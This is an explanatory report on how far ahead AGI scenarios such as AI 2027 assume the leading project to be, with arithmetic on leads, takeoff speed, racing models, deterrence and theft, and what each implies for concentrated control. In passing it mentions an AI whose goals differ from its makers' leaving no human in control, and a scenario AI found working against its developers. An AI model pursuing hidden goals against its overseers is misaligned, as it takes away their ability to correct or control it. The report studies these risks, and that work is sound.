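# How far ahead AGI scenarios assume the leading AI project is, and what follows for control

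## What a lead in months means and why it bears on control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people now do. Several companies, mainly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Forecasters often write scenarios about how this might go, which are dated stories that follow one possible course of events month by month. Early in the process, the writer has to decide how far the leading project is ahead of its rivals, and usually gives that lead in months.

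The size of the lead a scenario assumes affects who ends up in charge. Once AI systems can do a large part of AI research themselves, each generation can help build the next, and progress may become very fast. If one project is some months ahead when this begins, can the people who run it gain control that nobody can check? Such *concentrated control* means that one person, company, committee or government directs the most capable AI systems and no outside body (a court, a legislature, a rival company, another state) can stop it.

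In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against other American companies and a Chinese one called DeepCent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argued in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that if the AI turns out to have the goals its makers intended, power by default ends up with a two-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. If it turns out to have other goals, no human is in control, however long OpenBrain's lead was.

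### What counts as a lead

A *lead* is the number of calendar months a follower needs to reach the capability that the leading project has now. The same period is the follower's *lag*. Chips, staff and money help explain a lead, but a company with twice the chips and no better models does not yet have a lead.

A project's *domestic lead* is its lead over the nearest company in the same country, and its *foreign lead* is its lead over the nearest project in a rival country. The two can differ widely, and a government has very different options for influencing each. It can regulate or merge companies on its own soil. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to transfer the trailing American companies' data centres to the leader, OpenBrain. Against the foreign rival, DeepCent, it has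 only export restrictions, sabotage, military strikes or a treaty.

The size of a lead also depends on which models one compares, because companies do not release everything they have. The *released lead* is between models on public offer, and the *internal lead* is between the best models each project holds privately. In July 2027 of the scenario, the trailing American companies release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had privately in January. That six-month gap compares their public models with OpenBrain's private ones, so the internal lead is shorter if the trailing companies are also holding something back. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, discussed this in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He said that OpenBrain's private systems were often at least a few months beyond what the public could see, and that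 a closer race would probably make that gap smaller.

### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An *intelligence explosion* is a fast takeoff driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It does not have to wait for new chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a software feedback loop in which AI systems find better algorithms and training data that make the next AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Those systems then find further improvements on the same hardware.

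Nobody knows whether the loop would keep accelerating. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's performance, rounds of improvement come faster and faster. If it less than doubles performance, each round is smaller than the one before, and progress surges and then levels off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of acceleration at roughly even. Lifland described the same condition to AXRP using two parameters, M and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by M orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because AI systems get better at choosing what to try. The next tenfold gain then requires β orders of magnitude more accumulated research. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. The evidence for both values is thin so far. To estimate M, Lifland and his colleagues rely partly on asking people how much better the best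 researchers at AI companies are than the median ones.

Scenario writers use a *progress multiplier* to describe how fast a project is moving at a given moment. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it as the number of weeks of algorithmic research without AI help that would equal one week with it. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power but accounts for the time it takes to run experiments, which lowers it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder, with thirty copies for every human researcher, would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because somebody still has to decide what to test and then wait for the result.

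The last term is *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough to achieve complete world domination, and notes that this depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Concentrated control requires less, because a company could escape every check at home while foreign states were still well able to resist it.

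### The arithmetic of a lead

Let P be a project's progress, on any scale that rises with capability, and v the speed at which P grows. The formulas here are own derivation and the sums own arithmetic. The lead L satisfies

P_follower(t) = P_leader(t − L)

so the follower is today where the leader was L months ago. (Strictly, this looks back, whereas the definition of a lead looks forward to the follower's arrival. The two agree while the lead holds steady, and looking back has the advantage that one can check it.)

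The capability gap between the two projects is then whatever the leader has done in the last L months:

gap = P_leader(t) − P_leader(t − L)

At a steady speed, the gap is the leader's speed times its lead, v × L, so a two-month gap can be trivial or enormous depending on how fast the leader was moving.

Differentiating the equation for L gives the rate at which the lead changes:

dL/dt = 1 − v_follower(t) / v_leader(t − L)

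The denominator is the leader's speed L months ago, not its speed now. The follower is repeating progress the leader has already made, so it can keep the lead from growing by moving as fast as the leader did at that stage. If it moves at half that speed, the lead grows by half a month every month, and if it moves at one and a half times that speed, the lead shrinks by the same amount. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so if computing power grows similarly on both sides, the lead is for the moment holding at two months.

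If the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly L months late, the lead in months stays constant, but the capability gap widens as long as progress is accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related point about economic growth. When growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same trajectory.

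The effect can be strong, as in a toy model where output grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), a curve that rises ever more steeply as t approaches some date T. If the follower is two months behind, the leader has about 1.2 times the follower's output a year before T, twice as much two months before T, and five times as much half a month before T. Under exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. No real process can follow the toy curve to its end, so the size of the effect in a real takeoff depends on how much of the curve it follows.

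A lead can be measured by how long the same progress would have taken at the ordinary pace. In *AI 2027*, better algorithms supply about half of normal AI progress and growth in computing power supplies the other half. AIs that do research speed up only the algorithmic half. If they multiply algorithmic progress by m while computing power grows as usual, total progress runs at (m + 1)/2 times the normal speed, or 13 times for a multiplier of 25. A six-month lead held at that speed is worth 6 × 13 = 78 months, or about six and a half years, of ordinary progress (own arithmetic). Defence officials in the scenario worry about a six-month lead and wonder whether it would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare.

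The table below applies the same conversion to Kokotajlo and Lifland's four milestones. The multipliers are theirs, and the last two columns are this report's own arithmetic.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Total speed (normal = 1) | One month of lead, in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 3 | 3 months |
| Equals the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 13 | 13 months |
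| Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 250 | about 125 | about 10 years |
| Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | about 1,000 | about 83 years |

I would not lean on the bottom rows.

The conversion assumes that the leader has held the same speed for the whole length of its lead. OpenBrain never holds a multiplier of 25 for six months, because its multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to about 50 in September.

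Diminishing returns are a deeper problem, and *AI 2027* warns about them. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year, and then AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the possible improvements run out. The leader slows down as it nears that limit, the follower reaches it some months later, and the gap closes. A lead of six and a half ordinary years matters only if that many years' worth of improvements remain and the leader can use them before the follower has them too.

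Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the multipliers are largely matters of judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects less speed-up from AI before that point. A lower multiplier makes a month of lead at the start of takeoff worth correspondingly less.

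### Room for caution, and the loss of rivals

A longer lead has two effects on control, and they pull in opposite directions.

A lead gives the leading project time for caution. A project that is ten months ahead can stop for half a year of safety work and still be first, while one that is two weeks ahead cannot. Slowing down for safety work as much as the lead allows is called *spending the lead*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a strong lead for one power, such as the United States and its allies, among the ways to avoid chaotically fast progress, because that power could then take stabilising measures during the fastest stretch. How long a lead is needed depends on how hard it is to give AI systems the intended goals, a problem called alignment. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write a hopeful ending that would still work if alignment took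 longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but they could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

But a longer lead also leaves no rival able to act as a check. When several projects are close together, different people decide how each AI should behave, and each project has systems good enough to resist the others. No other project has such systems if the leader is years of ordinary progress ahead. Lifland thinks a closer race would make concentration of power at least a bit less likely for this reason, but could also make the racing worse, since the companies do not really trust each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same trade-off in merging all AGI development into a single project, which might relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety but might also increase the risk that a few people end up with the power.

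Rivals that are close to the leading company in capability may still fail to check its power. In Lifland's example, government officials use one company's AIs all the time and mostly do what its chief executive wants. That company can probably crush its competitors even if their models are nearly as good.

Since the domestic and foreign leads can differ, the balance between the two effects can vary. A long foreign lead with a short domestic one looks better in theory, because the companies have time to be careful, provided they can agree to use it, and can monitor one another. A short foreign lead with a long domestic one creates pressure to hurry and leaves no comparable company at home to object. OpenBrain is in roughly this position when its researchers find signs that their AI is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind, and the other American companies appear to be further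 back. Lifland now considers a close race between companies more likely than the scenario's single front-runner. He and his co-authors started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and by the time the field looked closer, the story was hard to change.

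## Estimates before 2024: past technology races and the length of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the rest that it could dictate the future. He had no AI race to measure, so he compared the gaps between the superpowers in earlier technology races with how long a takeoff might last.

### Six races between superpowers

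Bostrom's table covers six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
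| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom calls the figures very approximate and concludes that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical. Lags used to be far longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after Chinese potters did. He takes the difference as a sign that knowledge now spreads faster.

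The six gaps average 26 months (own arithmetic), but none of them is close to that. The three for rockets are four months or less, and the three for warheads are three years or more. Six cases are too few to build a theory on, but they hardly support a "typical" lead of about two years.

Bostrom then compares the lead with the length of takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, which is shorter than the gaps in the table, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had begun. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, so several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to overpower the others. If takeoff is about as long as the lead, either outcome is possible.

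In that middle case, the outcome depends a lot on the shape of the growth curve. In Bostrom's example, an AI system's capability doubles every 18 months until the "crossover", when the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold. If a second project follows the same curve one month behind, the leader is only 4% ahead at the crossover but about 40 times as capable by the time it reaches the thousandfold mark. With a four-month gap, the leader is 17% ahead at the crossover and ends up about 170 times as capable (own arithmetic). Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and real growth would slow down near physical limits. But it shows why he thought the front-runner might win outright even if a rival had already begun its own takeoff, a point Grace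 (2014) highlights in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading-group notes on the chapter.

The lead can also shrink or grow during the takeoff. Followers usually benefit from copying the leader, and a government may tax a front-runner or break it up. Bostrom compares the followers to racing cyclists, who save effort by riding in another rider's slipstream but lose this benefit if they drop too far back. A project that is far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries, because the leader has moved to methods that do not work on the follower's older systems. A leader with a long lead may also be better at keeping secrets, or able to sabotage its rivals. If AI systems do most of the leader's work, competitors have fewer of its employees to hire away or bribe.

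Bostrom distinguishes the number of people who build the system from the number who decide what it is for. Thousands might work on a project that a handful of people direct. Even that handful might not keep control. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, quotes his remark that conspirators must also worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders".

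### How a close race makes the leader careless

A year before the book, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the opposite danger, that a short lead leaves no time for caution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of coming first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

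A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the top two teams are Δ apart. The leader's safety level is then

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader can raise s to Δ/e before the runner-up has a reason to cut corners and pass it.

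With enmity e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity doubles the precautions and lowers the risk to 80%. The gap can also be expressed in months, because dropping all precautions gains a team exactly one unit in the model. If full precautions would take twelve months, a leader with a three-month lead and e = 1 uses that lead to take a quarter of them (own arithmetic).

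Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance is 42% for two teams and 67% for five (own calculation from the paper's model).

The risk also depends on what the teams know, and Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase it. In the same two-team case, the risk is 42% if both capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows either capability. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, while one that knows neither capability has to choose its precautions for an average race. In this model, knowing neither capability is never riskier than the alternatives, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

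A longer lead can only be good in this model, because the model ends when the first AI is built. What the winner then does to everyone else is reflected only in the enmity parameter, e, which would be close to 1 for a team that expects to live under a rival's unchecked control. The model can therefore be used to calculate how much caution a lead allows, but not the harm that the same lead might do afterwards.

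*IAEA Solution* (2022) notes that earlier models of this kind are static and have a known finishing line. It finds that, in some cases, a leader can share some technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the follower is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

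### Can a lead be decisive without a sudden jump?

Bostrom's comparison seems to suggest that a gradual takeoff would keep any one project from dominating. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for something like this in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them. Even in wartime, allies share what they have until only a handful of blocs are left. A small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the world eventually overtakes it.

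On this view, one project could win outright only if AI were an unusual technology. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. With a 1,000-fold jump, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. But a project with a hundred-billion-dollar budget would need only a 100-fold jump to match the 10,000-fold case (own arithmetic), so the argument gets weaker as the leading projects grow.

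One reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing on that scale. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He and Bostrom disagree mostly about how likely such changes are.

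The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for a single project to pull far ahead of everybody else. In a passage that Brundage quotes in his review of Bostrom's book, Hanson describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good modules, which he takes to mean that there is no one place to improve it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to show that a lead could be decisive without any jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted that growth might be continuous and spread over many projects. A soft takeoff, as he used the term, is roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. His argument then goes as follows:

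1. In the industrial era, a country some thirty years ahead of the others in technology could have overpowered them.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, the same advantage takes only 3 years to 0.3 years of lead.
3. A leading project could hold a lead of that length, because it can hoard its own discoveries while still using what others publish, sell or let slip.
4. So one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff.

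Kokotajlo added that the argument fails if takeoff also makes secrets leak at least ten times as fast. If every discovery leaks after three years, followers know what the leader knew three years ago, so a lead that rests on secrecy cannot be much longer than that. If leaks come ten times as fast, the limit drops to about 3.6 months, and a lead of that length is decisive only at the very fastest end of Kokotajlo's range (own arithmetic).

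Hoarding discoveries also builds a lead slowly unless the leader does a large share of the world's research. If the leader makes a tenth of all discoveries and keeps them secret while everyone else shares, the others move at nine tenths of its speed. They fall behind by a tenth of a month every month, so a lead of 0.3 years takes three years to build. If the leader makes half of all discoveries, the same lead takes about seven months (own arithmetic). Christiano was thinking of a small group and Kokotajlo of a dominant one, which may explain much of their disagreement.

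Some replies disputed the historical premise. One reader pointed out that if the Germany of 1939 were moved back to 1910, it would lose the trade and supply networks its army depended on, so it might not be able to fuel or replace its more advanced weapons.

Others expected rivals to join forces. In AI Impacts' copy of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo paraphrases this view as saying that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and that coalitions will form against it. In *Soft-hard takeoff*, Rice guesses that Christiano reasoned similarly, believing that runners-up with AI almost as good as the leader's could fight back fairly effectively. "Almost as good" is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's curve, on which a one-month lag can mean a fortyfold difference. It fits better if capability grows steadily, or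 if extra capability soon stops being useful in a conflict.

Christiano and others commented on the essay, and Kokotajlo planned a much improved version. But as he reports in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, within a few months he realised that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed". He advised against including the post in a review of the best posts of 2019, and set out a better version of the argument together with the flaw. The range of 0.3 to 3 years is therefore weak evidence about how long a decisive lead would have to be. His method has held up better. It divides the number of years of ordinary progress that would be decisive by the speed of takeoff, and one can redo the calculation with other numbers.

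### Karnofsky's fictional company

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of posts in 2022 on *nearcasting*, his term for asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world much like today's. The posts follow Magma, a fictional company he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a response to the series, Magma has good reason to think it can build such a system within a year. It has more than six months, but less than two years, to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy one.

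Karnofsky stipulates this lead to set up his question of how Magma should align and deploy its AI. It matches none of the races in Bostrom's table, where no gap falls between 4 and 36 months, but it lies entirely within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo had thought could be decisive. If he was even roughly right, the time Magma has for safety work could also be enough for it to overpower everyone else, and the rest of the world would depend on what the company chose to do.

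### What bombs and rockets can tell us about software

The longest leads Bostrom cites come from weapons, and it is not obvious that even those were decisive. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949. According to Productivity Readers, Bostrom thought this gave it the power to dominate the world, and he explained American restraint by the moral, political, economic and human costs of a nuclear war. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* similarly says that the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but did not push its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American military, favoured a preventive war.

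Sceptics point out that the early bombs were few and fairly small. A reader in Grace's discussion adds that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and had a good air force by 1945. This counterfactual can't be tested. But if a 49-month monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history may not have been decisive, the length of a lead is a poor guide to how much power it gives.

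Which side led the ICBM race depends on the milestone used to measure the lead. *Are you really in a race?* dates the first successful Soviet ICBM test to 26 August 1957, and by 7 November an American report was warning of a "missile gap". Many American experts believed they were behind and called for a rapid build-up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg later described a 1961 intelligence estimate that put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. Bostrom's table puts the United States four months ahead because it uses the dates the missiles entered service, in 1959 and 1960. The Soviet Union was ahead by date of first successful test, but by 1961 it was behind by about ten to one in missiles ready for use. An AI project could similarly be first to develop a capability but lack the chips to run enough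 copies of its system.

All six gaps in the table are also foreign leads, between two governments. They don't measure one company's domestic lead over another, which may be much shorter when staff change jobs and researchers publish. The table has a selection problem too, because Bostrom chose technologies that the superpowers were racing to get. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but he only got rich, and every developed country now has electricity. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and suggests that private development could spread AI's military uses quickly and leave little reward for being first. But it deals mainly with advanced but narrow systems, and the comparison might not hold for a system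 that can do AI research.

Soviet spies had obtained many details of the American bomb design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years because it had to build reactors and produce the nuclear material. The 49 months therefore include a lot of construction time that theft could not have eliminated. Someone who steals software gets the working product. A reader in Grace's discussion remarked that someone defecting from a joint AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. Bostrom recognized that his examples were not ideal in this respect, and suggested that mathematical discoveries might be closer to AI, since they need no new physical infrastructure and mathematicians often publish them.

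Another exchange among Grace's readers considered whether a follower with the leader's code would catch up at once. One reader wondered why a government that was watching its rival closely could not simply run the same program. A later reply said the follower might be delayed because it could take a while to accept that its own approach will not win, and because the code may be written for different computing resources. The likelihood of theft depends on security, which Kokotajlo thinks is poor. He said in an interview with Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies tell him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies.

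Theft can cut a lead of years down to the time it takes to get the stolen system running. The lead may then grow again, because the thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft but not the leader's chips or researchers. In a slow takeoff, a few weeks' delay would hardly matter. On the last stretch of Bostrom's curve, if the thief needed a month to get the stolen system running, the leader's system would by then be 40 times as capable as the stolen one.

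## Situational Awareness: a two-month lead against a two-year lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and he expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by the end of the decade. Much of the essay is about how far ahead of China the United States needs to be when that happens, and he gives several figures for that lead.

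| Lead over China | What Aschenbrenner expects from it |
|---|---|
| One, two or three years | A military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991 |
| "A couple years" | Complete dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons |
| "Mere months" | Possibly a decisive advantage, if the intelligence explosion is fast |
| Two years | A "healthy" lead, with time for safety work and for calming the international situation |
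| One to two years | At least a reasonable margin for safety |
| One to two months | No margin for safety |

All of these leads are over foreign rivals, and none was measured. Aschenbrenner gives the healthy lead only as "say 2 years", and he says the essay draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

### Why a few months could be decisive and still leave no time

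In Aschenbrenner's argument, a lead of a few months may be enough to overpower a rival but too short for any caution. Both can be true if takeoff is fast enough. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's chapter on takeoff, he imagines a company running the equivalent of 100 million human researchers on its chips. These AI researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimates that this progress would add five or more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of *effective compute*, the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. He compares the gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student.

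If effective compute grows by five OOMs a year, a project two months ahead has about seven times as much as its rival. At the ordinary pace of about one OOM a year, it would have only one and a half times as much (own arithmetic). The seven-fold gap might separate roughly human-level AI from something clearly superhuman, but the leader would lose it if it stopped making progress for two months.

The case for "mere months" therefore depends on a fast takeoff, and Aschenbrenner presents an objection to that from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Bradbury argues that they lack the computing power for experiments, and that millions of automated researchers sharing one company's chips would too. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on the wrong things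 and did not know the companies' methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly has far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but does not seem to be far ahead in algorithms. He concludes that a million times the research effort might make progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

He also makes a rough calculation to show that progress would not fizzle out. Algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years, while research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Another hundredfold gain would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next such gain might need only ten times as many. The calculation's weak point is that the companies' computing power also grew during those four years, by about half an order of magnitude a year on his figures. The extra experiments this allowed may explain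 some of the hundredfold gain, and computing power would not grow in the same way in a takeoff driven by software alone.

Aschenbrenner also describes a slower version, in which AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27, by about three in 2027–28 and by ten in 2028–29. A two-month lead would then be worth about six months of ordinary progress in 2027–28 and about twenty months in 2028–29 (this report's calculation).

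### The Gulf War

For longer leads, Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

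Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary speed, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's 20-to-30-year technological lead in the Gulf War. Kokotajlo used the same method in 2019, and it roughly supports the upper part of Aschenbrenner's range. To match the Gulf War lead, a one-year lead would require progress at 20 to 30 times the ordinary speed, and a three-month lead 80 to 120 times (own arithmetic). The Gulf War comparison therefore cannot support his claim about a lead of "mere months". He bases that claim on hacking that shuts down a rival's military, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new bioweapons.

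The comparison also leaves out the time needed to turn a software lead into a military one. The coalition's soldiers already had their better weapons, and its aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. An AI project that is two years ahead has better software, but someone still has to design, build and deploy the weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories would do this quickly, though he allows that robotics might add a few years. If both sides face the same delay, the leader stays ahead, but the follower has several years in which it can see that it is losing and still has a working military.

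How much an industrial lead would add depends on the growth rate. Aschenbrenner mentions growth of 30% a year and beyond, possibly several doublings a year. A country two years ahead on the same growth path has an economy about 1.7 times as large if growth is 30% a year, and 16 times as large if the economy doubles twice a year (own arithmetic). A 1.7-fold advantage would help in a war but would hardly guarantee victory.

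### Could a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to overcome those too. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could get behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. He also raises the possibility of deactivating the weapons remotely.

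He does not estimate how reliable any of this would be, and it would have to be extremely reliable. His example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped "99%". The remaining 1% is three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

The idea is not absurd, because several layers of attack and defence could do much better than one. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, a surprise attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one, and missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping each survivor. If all these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead lands is 63%. If both layers work 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 1% (own arithmetic).

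But failures of this kind are unlikely to be independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others, and a method of hiding one submarine can hide the fleet. The attacker also cannot test its system against the real target, so its government would have to risk its cities on a system that had never faced the enemy's countermeasures. The weaker side would react too, perhaps by building more warheads or by ordering its forces to launch at the first sign of an attack. Neither response requires superintelligence, though the second would make an accidental war more likely.

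A lead of only a few months looks weakest here, because the drones and interceptors take factories and time to build. Hacking needs less of both and might paralyse a government's command network, but a submarine crew with standing orders could still retaliate.

The dispute matters for control because a surviving nuclear force would be an outside check that does not depend on AI. If even a few warheads were likely to get through, China could deter an invasion no matter how far behind its AI was. But China could not stop an American government or company from taking unchecked power at home.

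### How far ahead was the West in 2024?

Aschenbrenner cites one direct observation of a lag measured in months. Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed comparable to GPT-4 on LMSys, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. The observation covers only one model, and these votes may be a poor guide to how well a system can do AI research.

This is also only the lead in released models, and OpenAI might have had something much better in private. But in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. If she was right, the internal lead over China in 2024 was probably not much longer than the lead in released models.

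Aschenbrenner thinks China's disadvantage in chips is modest. Chinese factories could make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia used for its A100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B gave perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. If both countries spend the same amount, that difference sets China back about four to six months at one OOM a year (own arithmetic). He concedes that people disagree about what share of the Chinese chips are usable, and that nobody knew how many China could make. But he expects electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

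He sees the main Western advantage in algorithms. He writes that it "may well" be equivalent to a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times as large "in a few years", and calls this a reasonably comfortable lead. One can convert it into time with

lead in years = log₁₀(edge) / (OOMs the follower gains per year)

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Together they give about a tenfold gain a year, so a 10x edge is a lead of about one year and a 100x edge a lead of about two (our calculation). A study of language models from 2012 to 2023 by the research group Epoch AI also found that algorithmic efficiency grew roughly threefold a year, and the research institute RAND uses the same figure.

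The same rates suggest that the upper figure is optimistic. If China made no algorithmic progress, an American lead starting from zero would reach 10x after two years and 100x only after four (own arithmetic). For a 100x edge "in a few years", the United States would need a large head start or a breakthrough well above the trend. Aschenbrenner expects a breakthrough. He thinks AI companies are running out of text to train on, and that whoever finds a way around this *data wall* will be able to improve its models when others cannot, however many chips they have. The lead could not then be converted into years, because the follower could not catch up by buying more computing power.

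If China built a cluster three times as large as America's, the lead the United States gets from a 10x algorithmic edge would shrink to about six months (this report's calculation).

### Why he expects theft to erase the lead

Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of both the algorithmic methods and the finished model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he warns that American companies will leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and some of them talk about their work at parties in San Francisco. He thinks someone could explain the essential methods in an hour-long call. He answers the objection that copying also takes practical know-how by saying that Chinese teams have already learned to carry out large training runs and should be able to apply that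 experience to better methods.

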